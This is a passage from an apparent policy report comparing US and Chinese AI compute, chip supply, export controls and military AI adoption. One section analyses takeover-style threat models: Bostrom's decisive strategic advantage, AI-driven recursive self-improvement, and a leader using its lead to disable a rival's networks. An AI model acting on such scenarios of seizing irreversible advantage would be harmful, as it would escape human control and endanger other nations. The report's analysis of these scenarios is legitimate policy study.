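| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. (The older 910C scores higher than the 950 because it doesn't natively support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100's 16-bit speed.)

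Not all of this will be in use. In the part of Inner Mongolia where Huawei has a large data centre, about 76% of the rack space is occupied. If the same share of Huawei's 2026 output goes into use, that is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in 2026, each worth nearly four H100s, or 23 million H100-equivalents in total. **Nvidia would therefore need about 11 days to match the compute that goes into use from Huawei's full year of production.** If 24% of Nvidia's output also went unused, the figure would be 14 days.

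These numbers are uncertain, particularly for smuggled memory, but even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out other Chinese and US suppliers. If Cambricon meets its target of 500,000 chips and they perform like its earlier ones, they would add perhaps 130,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

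Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM, and together they equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's 950PR chip can do some work without HBM, but it is a poor substitute for chips with HBM when a model has to generate long answers.

### What the state does about the shortage

The Chinese state pays for parts of the supply chain that private investors would avoid. Its main chip fund, the Big Fund, plans to spend $48 billion in its third phase, with lithography as an explicit target, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. State money hasn't been enough so far. SMEE, a state-backed lithography company, started in 2002 and has sold almost none of its machines for 90-nanometre chips, a generation that leading chipmakers reached two decades ago. Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines because they produce more working chips,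 so SMEE gets little of the factory experience it needs to improve.

Orders to buy domestic chips are meant to solve this kind of problem. In early 2026, just after Washington cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale, Chinese customs officers were told to block it, AI Central reported. The H200 is much better than any chip Huawei makes. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The policy leaves developers with less compute now, but Huawei gains customers who find faults in its software and fund its next chips. Whether this benefits China depends on how soon the chips improve. If the next few years decide who leads in AI, China is giving up compute when it would be most useful.

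The state is also trying to make better use of the computing power China already has. MERICS describes a national computing network, launched in 2021, that is supposed to connect data centres across the country and move more computing work to western China, where land and power are cheap. Peng Cheng Lab and Huawei lead one part of the network, which combines different kinds of chips. The lab's director, Gao Wen, predicted that people would buy computing power like electricity, without caring where it came from.

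Many Chinese cities hand out compute vouchers, which pay part of a small developer's bill for rented chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025. Vouchers help start-ups that couldn't otherwise afford to train a model, but they don't increase the supply of chips. If the shortage is real, vouchers mostly change who gets to use the existing chips.

### Idle data centres and plentiful electricity

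China has had idle data centres and a chip shortage at the same time. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build, often far from customers and with chips that suited few of them. A large training run needs thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them, so ten small centres with different chips can't easily replace one large one, even if a national network links them.

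The 80% figure is probably out of date, since demand has grown enormously. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply couldn't keep up. The 76% occupancy in Inner Mongolia also suggests a smaller problem, though occupied racks aren't necessarily in heavy use. But local plans still far exceed what has been built. Trivium found that projects already operating in Inner Mongolia accounted for only 7.46% of planned investment.

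Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests that buildings are easier to get than working equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images to follow its construction. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but didn't start operating until about May 2026. Scarce chips may explain much of that delay, though the images can't confirm it. By August the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A second Inner Mongolian site, which ByteDance may use, has 123,000 and could reach 388,000 in late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

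China has a much clearer advantage in electricity. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run only part of the time, but the difference is still very large.

The inefficiency of Chinese chips offsets some of that advantage. The two Inner Mongolian sites need about 2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, or perhaps 2 including supporting equipment, and does the work of 2.5 H100s, so it needs only about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. All of Huawei's 2026 output would still need less than 2 gigawatts, which China could supply easily. Nvidia's would need about 18 gigawatts, spread over many countries but mostly in the United States. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips without much trouble, but it can't make up for a shortage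 of chips.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese developers have become very good at saving compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it processes each token with only a few specialised parts of the network. Training a model of the same size that used every parameter on every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers and compressed the data that the model stores about earlier text, so the model fetches less from memory when it generates text.

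The scarcity of computing power seems to have encouraged Chinese research on efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and faster inference after the American export controls of 2022. The timing fits, but the study can't rule out that Chinese researchers would have made the same shift anyway as models became expensive to run.

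These methods help explain how China can have about a seventh of America's compute and still be only months behind. Following also takes less compute than leading, because a developer that knows an approach works can skip many failed experiments, and distillation saves more. But American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips. Efficiency therefore reduces the compute everyone needs to reach a given level of ability, and does less to close the gap between the leaders and the rest. It also helps less with serving users, because a company that halves its compute per token can serve twice as many people, but a rival with seven times the compute can do the same.

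### When could Chinese supply catch up?

Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. In an optimistic case, where Chinese memory production grows faster than most analysts expect, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still only 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

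Memory should become less of a problem for Huawei between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, but expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chips will get more computing power out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's slow processors will hold it back more than they do today.

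Huawei has brought the launch of the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), a report in a Russian computing publication. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950. If it arrives on time, Nvidia's lead per chip in 2027 would be about ninefold, rather than the 17.5-fold that Epoch AI calculated against the 950. However, the earlier launch would not increase the supply of memory.

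In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor layers, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It intends to try this on phone chips first and to use it in Ascend chips from 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers from 2028. Stacking also makes defects a bigger problem, because one bad layer can ruin the whole chip.

Matching TSMC's processes would probably require China to build its own EUV lithography machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated when China might have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use. It took the time ASML and the wider industry had needed and added it to either the date China's efforts began or the date of its current prototypes.

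| Machine | Counting from the start of China's efforts | Counting from current prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates rest almost entirely on ASML's history. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can use AI in its research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones by 2030. China could also be slower, since ASML relied on the world's best suppliers of lenses and lasers and worked closely with TSMC. Even if Patel is right, commercial production with EUV could come much later, since ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for about 13 years before chipmakers reached that stage.

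The forecast also depends on how fast American supply grows. The world's new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that rate Huawei would fall further behind even if it doubled its output every year. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, the same doubling would let Huawei catch up in under five years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute, measured by power use, will rise only modestly, from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

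A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* was more optimistic about China, giving it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 because it might have EUV by then while American companies run short of electricity. Both would probably have to happen. A power shortage could slow American growth, but the chips already installed would keep running, and China would still need to make tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year to pass them. If China doesn't have commercial EUV machines before the late 2030s, parity before then would require stacked chips to work far better than expected or American investment to collapse.

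## Would a lead in AI become lasting economic and military power?

American developers are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Some writers think a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, because the leader can use its AI to speed up its AI research. Others think power goes to the country that uses a technology most widely, whoever invents it.

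### Could a small lead become decisive?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a lead in AI could become a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough to let one project dominate the world. In Bostrom's model, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Effort grows slowly while people do the research. Once AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless the remaining problems get harder just as fast.

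Bostrom thought that if this process took only days, the first project would probably finish before any rival had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome was possible. China's lag is in that range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive during such a process.

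Faster AI progress doesn't by itself lengthen the time lag between countries. If Chinese developers go through the same stages as American ones eight months later, they stay eight months behind however fast progress becomes, although the difference in ability at any given moment grows as progress speeds up. The lead can become permanent only if Chinese developers start taking longer to go through those stages, or if the leader uses the eight months to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's weapons or computer networks.

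The history of nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that a country leading in AI would use its lead to stop a rival from catching up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet programme. It had few bombs for much of that time and little wish to start another war. A government with a much more powerful technology might choose differently, but it would still have to decide to use that technology against its rival.

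The more realistic danger for China is slower progress. A laboratory that relies on AI for its research needs compute both to run the AI and to carry out experiments, so China's chip shortage should hold it back more as AI does more of the research.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On those figures, Anthropic would have improved its models at roughly 1.2 times its earlier pace without that assistance.

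The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The speed-up may also be narrow, since Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

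METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, expecting AI to automate AI research sooner than before but less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. AI can supply a great deal of research labour, but that labour may achieve little without more chips for experiments. A doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this objection, though a shortage of chips could still appear later.

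China is badly placed whether research labour or experiments matter more, because American companies can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

### What is an eight-month lag worth?

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

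If a follower is L months behind and horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long. At the current pace, an eight-month lag is about 2.2 doublings, so the leader can do tasks nearly five times as long. At the pace METR estimated in early 2025, a doubling every seven months, the same lag would let the leader do tasks only about twice as long.

| Horizons double every | Lag of 4.5 months | Lag of 8 months |
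|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Leader 2.4 times ahead; follower at 11 hours | Leader 4.7 times ahead; follower at 6 hours |
| 7 months | Leader 1.6 times ahead; follower at 17 hours | Leader 2.2 times ahead; follower at 12 hours |

This assumes that Chinese models follow the same trend a fixed time later, and that a lag measured on other benchmarks also applies to METR's tasks. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models by the same factor would not change the ratios in the table.

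The ratio also stays the same as long as both countries' models improve at the same rate. If American horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months but Chinese horizons doubled every five, a ratio of 4.7 would grow to about nine in a year.

A model with a time horizon five times as long isn't five times as useful. A company with the weaker model can often split a 27-hour job into shorter ones and pay an engineer to check each part. The measure also leaves out much work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An American company gains little from having the better model for work that no model does well.

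### Have followers kept up?

Chinese developers have mostly copied American advances within months. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the full version of o1. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and, on one measure, was about four and a half months in early December 2026.

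There is no sign yet that Chinese developers are dropping onto a slower path, but each month of lag now represents more progress. If American developers are moving at twice their old pace, a lag of four and a half months equals nine months at the old pace, more than the earlier average of seven. If they are moving at 1.4 times the old pace, it equals about six months, slightly less than that average. The lags were also measured on different scales, so the evidence can't settle whether the American lead in ability has grown.

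Followers have been quick partly because of distillation, which requires access to the leader's models. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would prevent rivals from distilling it while still benefiting from its use. China's lag could grow before anyone outside the companies noticed if delays between staff access and public release, such as the one with Mythos Preview, became much longer.

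### Does power go to the inventor or the user?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it. Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. A country that spreads one throughout its economy becomes more productive, and over decades it can become the leading power. Ding contrasts this with the older idea that a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

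*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of four reviews with Ding's reply, goes through the historical cases:

- **Britain** led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to use in one industry after another. Some of them learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.
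- **Germany** made the famous breakthroughs in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain. American factories in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.
- **Japan** dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and seemed likely to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, including services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

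In each case, Ding gives most of the credit to education that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers, rather than a few brilliant scientists.

Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that China is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions, a gap Ding calls a "diffusion deficit". To measure it, Ding split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion groups. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation but about 47th for diffusion. In a book, Ding points to similar weaknesses in software engineering skills and companies' use of digital technology, and concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI.

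The reviewers raised several objections. Daniel Drezner argued that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and that their benefits take so long to arrive that few politicians would plan for them. The first American power stations, for example, opened in the 1880s, but factories did not make their largest productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s.

David Kang argued that Japan was too small to overtake the United States anyway, whereas China has four times the American population and could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak, Japan had about 85% of American GDP per person and 71% of total American GDP. China has about 65% of total American GDP, and its GDP per person is much further behind than Japan's was.

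Ding's theory explains the past better than the theory of decisive leads, but it rests on a few cases, and AI could spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to replace their machines and often their buildings to make good use of electric motors, while an office can start using a new AI model the day it is released. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the other reviewers, asked whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers. If it did, a leader in AI research could also lead in using AI, and the two theories would predict the same winner.

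### Who uses AI more?

There are few good comparisons of AI use in China and OECD states. China officially reports that more than 30% of its larger manufacturers, those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), used AI by the end of 2025. That group includes many fairly small firms. The OECD reports that about 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, as did about half of firms with 250 or more. China may be ahead among mid-sized factories, but the two figures cover different industries and may define AI use differently.

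The figures for individual use differ even more. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of its population, according to its official internet survey. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese apps, so its figure for China is probably too low.

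Chinese public services can adopt models quickly. By March 2025, less than two months after R1 came out, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had started using DeepSeek's models, according to medical researchers who worried that this was too fast. Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "digital employees" for government work. But installing a model doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, yet a separate evaluation in one ministry found no evidence that it made staff more productive. Comparable evaluations of the Chinese projects seem scarce.

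China is clearly ahead in factory robots. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a podcast interview with Ding, raised the possibility that China's technology companies and open-source models were closing its diffusion deficit. They might be, since free models remove one cost of adoption, AI Plus gives officials a reason to promote it, and Ding's ranking predates ChatGPT. But free models don't supply the engineers who fit AI into an ordinary company's work, and Ding's historical cases suggest that those engineers matter most.

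If Ding is right, China could gain a lot of economic power from AI without ever having the best model, or it could reach its 2030 goal and gain much less than it hoped.

### What does China's army want from AI?

Chinese military writers describe three stages of modernisation. An army first acquires engines and armour, then connects its sensors and weapons through networks, and finally uses AI to interpret what the sensors detect, propose plans and coordinate unmanned weapons. These writers call the last stage "intelligentised" warfare and expect the advantage to go to the side that understands the battle and makes decisions faster. Xi Jinping has urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed up the change.

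The PLA is drawn to AI partly because it doubts its own officers. PLA newspapers have for years published complaints about the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends a decision might help such commanders.

Much of the technology is supposed to come through military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi it became a central part of defence policy. The policy is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and make arms companies compete with outsiders, partly by making it easier for civilian firms to bid for military contracts. A firm that wins a public contract may later be invited to bid for secret ones, which can be more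 profitable, and registered suppliers can receive subsidies. The state therefore doesn't have to order most companies to work for the army, though it can also prepare to call on them in a war. Ha (2026) judged in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China was probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes.

### What has the army bought?

The most detailed public evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked a sample by hand. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won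 two or more:

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The traditional arms industry still gets most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. But nearly three quarters of the 338 companies report no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system.

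This suggests that military-civil fusion is working to some extent, although McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy caused the change. Some of these companies also have ties to the state they do not report. For example, iFlytek, one of the government's "national team" of AI companies, sold its subsidiary iFlytek Digital, but iFlytek executives still controlled it after the sale.

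The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study could not include classified contracts, so the real total is almost certainly much higher. The number of notices between May and December rose about 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, apparently a slip). That is steady growth, but public contracts alone cannot show whether the PLA is changing how it would fight.

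The data also end just before R1 made DeepSeek famous. In November 2026, a report by two US House committees cited newer procurement records. The PLA had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for cyber exercises, including "intelligent attack", and had explored using Chinese models for software development and medical records, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the offices of Zhipu, now Z.ai, several times, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed. A later Georgetown study of thousands of PLA requests found interest in drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision systems (The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*). These requests show what the PLA wants, but it may be years before it can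 use such systems.

The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 called China's military buildup "historic" and warned that it was making the United States more vulnerable (Noury (2025), *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). It judged that the PLA expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A year later, a Washington consultancy estimated that China was spending more on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Much of the threat the Pentagon described comes from missiles, ships and nuclear weapons, so China would be a formidable military power even if its AI were mediocre.

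### Why doesn't a good model make a good army?

Language models learn from mostly public text and code. Military systems also need radar returns, sonar recordings and examples of how an enemy behaves in battle. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the PLA has very little recent combat data of its own. It can use exercises and simulations instead, but *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) warns of falsified training certificates, maintenance records and proficiency reports. AI trained on those records would overestimate how capable units are.

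Military systems are also harder to test than software. A programmer can run a model's code, see it fail and ask for another version, but a missile defence system may not get a second attempt. An enemy will disguise targets, jam sensors and feed in false information, so good results on a test range are only weak evidence of how a system would perform in a war.

PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which Jones and colleagues think could slow decisions and cause confusion in combat. AI that recommends a strike within seconds saves little time if two people then have to agree on it. The PLA has also purged many senior commanders, which might make the remaining officers reluctant to take responsibility for trusting or overruling a machine. Party leaders might respond by using AI to keep more decisions in Beijing, but that would make the PLA more dependent on communications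 that an enemy would try to cut.

Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with targets that appear unexpectedly and with operations that combine ground, air and naval forces. AI could help with both, because they depend on combining information quickly. But the services have to share their data first, and having a better model won't make them do so. Jones and colleagues also stress that the PLA has improved in almost every area, and that every army, including America's, would face serious problems in a war between major powers.

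### Has the United States done better?

The American armed forces have also struggled to adopt AI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone video and other images. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after employees protested. By 2024, about seven years after the project began, American forces were using it to help choose targets for air strikes. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds.

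According to The Decoder, the Georgetown researchers still gave the United States the advantage in computing power and operational experience, but thought that slow procurement and conflicts with AI companies were weakening it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the PLA in public, so the PLA may get China's best models with less argument. However, a company that can't refuse may also be less willing to warn that a system isn't ready.

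For most military uses, a lag of four to eight months in models is small compared with the years that the American and Chinese armies take to put a system into service. Cyber operations are the main exception, because an attacker can use a new model almost immediately, without first building weapons or retraining troops. Chinese models were especially weak at cyberattacks in 2026, so the American lead probably matters most there.

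## Do export controls on chips and chipmaking tools work?

Export controls have probably cut China's computing power by a lot, but Chinese developers still build models only a few months behind the best American ones. Controls on chipmaking machines look harder to evade than controls on finished chips, which traders can smuggle and foreign data centres can rent out. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms bear much of the cost.

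### Who holds the chokepoints?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. AI chips depend on several chokepoints.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens is German) |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
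| Advanced DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching, coating and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |

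Suppliers keep more control over some of these products than others after selling them. An AI chip works for years without any help from Nvidia, so Nvidia loses most of its control once the chip ships. A lithography machine is easier to control because it weighs many tonnes, has a known serial number, and needs spare parts and visiting engineers. Photoresist spoils within months, so a Chinese chipmaker can't stockpile it for long.

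The United States holds more of these chokepoints than any other country, but not those in lithography or manufacturing. Taiwan is outside the OECD, but it has cooperated closely with American export controls and added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025.

### How an export licence rule works

Whether an American exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Commerce Department publishes lists of controlled items and of restricted buyers (the Entity List). Officials review licence applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse almost all applications, while "case-by-case review" leaves them free to approve.

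The main test for AI chips is a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The first rule set a limit of 4,800 but covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for China with the same processor and slower links.

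| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Denied |

The gap in the rule that allowed sales of the H800 was serious. Jin and colleagues point out that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and added a lower tier for chips like the H20, starting at a score of 2,400. Nvidia gave the H20 a score of 2,368, just under the threshold. The rule did not measure memory speed, which was the H20's main strength.

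The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Its foreign direct product rule covers an item if certain American technology or software went into it, or if the factory used important equipment derived from such technology. For example, TSMC's factories in Taiwan use machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, so TSMC needs an American licence to ship an AI chip it makes for a Chinese designer if the chip is fast enough. A separate rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. ASML's machines, for instance, use light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

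A foreign company that ignored these rules would risk fines and the loss of American machines, parts and software, which would be ruinous for TSMC or ASML. But the rules depend on suppliers knowing who their real customers are. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that TSMC made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei after another Chinese company ordered them.

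### From October 2022 to the H200

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular companies, above all Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it extended its controls to China as a whole, covering the fastest AI chips, machines for making advanced chips, and work by Americans at advanced Chinese chip plants. The Netherlands, which had kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019, and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls, after Chinese companies had had months to stockpile it.

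The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration let sales resume. In December 2025 it agreed to sales of the much faster H200, with the US government taking 25%. The rule that followed in January 2026 allows case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory speed. It also caps sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

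Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks said Nvidia had received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). That could add substantially to Huawei's 2026 output of about 870,000 H100-equivalents. But approval did not guarantee delivery, because Chinese customs officers had orders to block the H200. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

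### What Congress is about to change

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three export control measures (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote that week. Congress was on track to pass the measures within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). They were not yet law on 9 December.

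| Measure | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips; licences for remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to restrict more chipmaking machines, with 150 days to align their rules |

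The bills had been in Congress for months when they gained support, after it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, previously had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling. American officials suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denies passing on any sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill.

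The Blackwell ban changes the least at first, because the administration already refuses those sales. Its main effect is to stop the president, for 18 months, from agreeing to them as part of a deal. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The bill also rules out blanket approvals.

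The remote access provision could matter more. At present, a Chinese company can use a Malaysian data centre to legally rent Nvidia chips that it could not legally import. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) explained that lawmakers had proposed a separate Remote Access Security Act to give the Commerce Department power over such deals. A licence requirement could still allow some deals, so its effect will depend on how officials treat the applications.

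The MATCH Act is weaker than the version its sponsors first proposed. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the act would still bar the use of American technology in several important tools that China can buy now.

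### How well do the controls bind?

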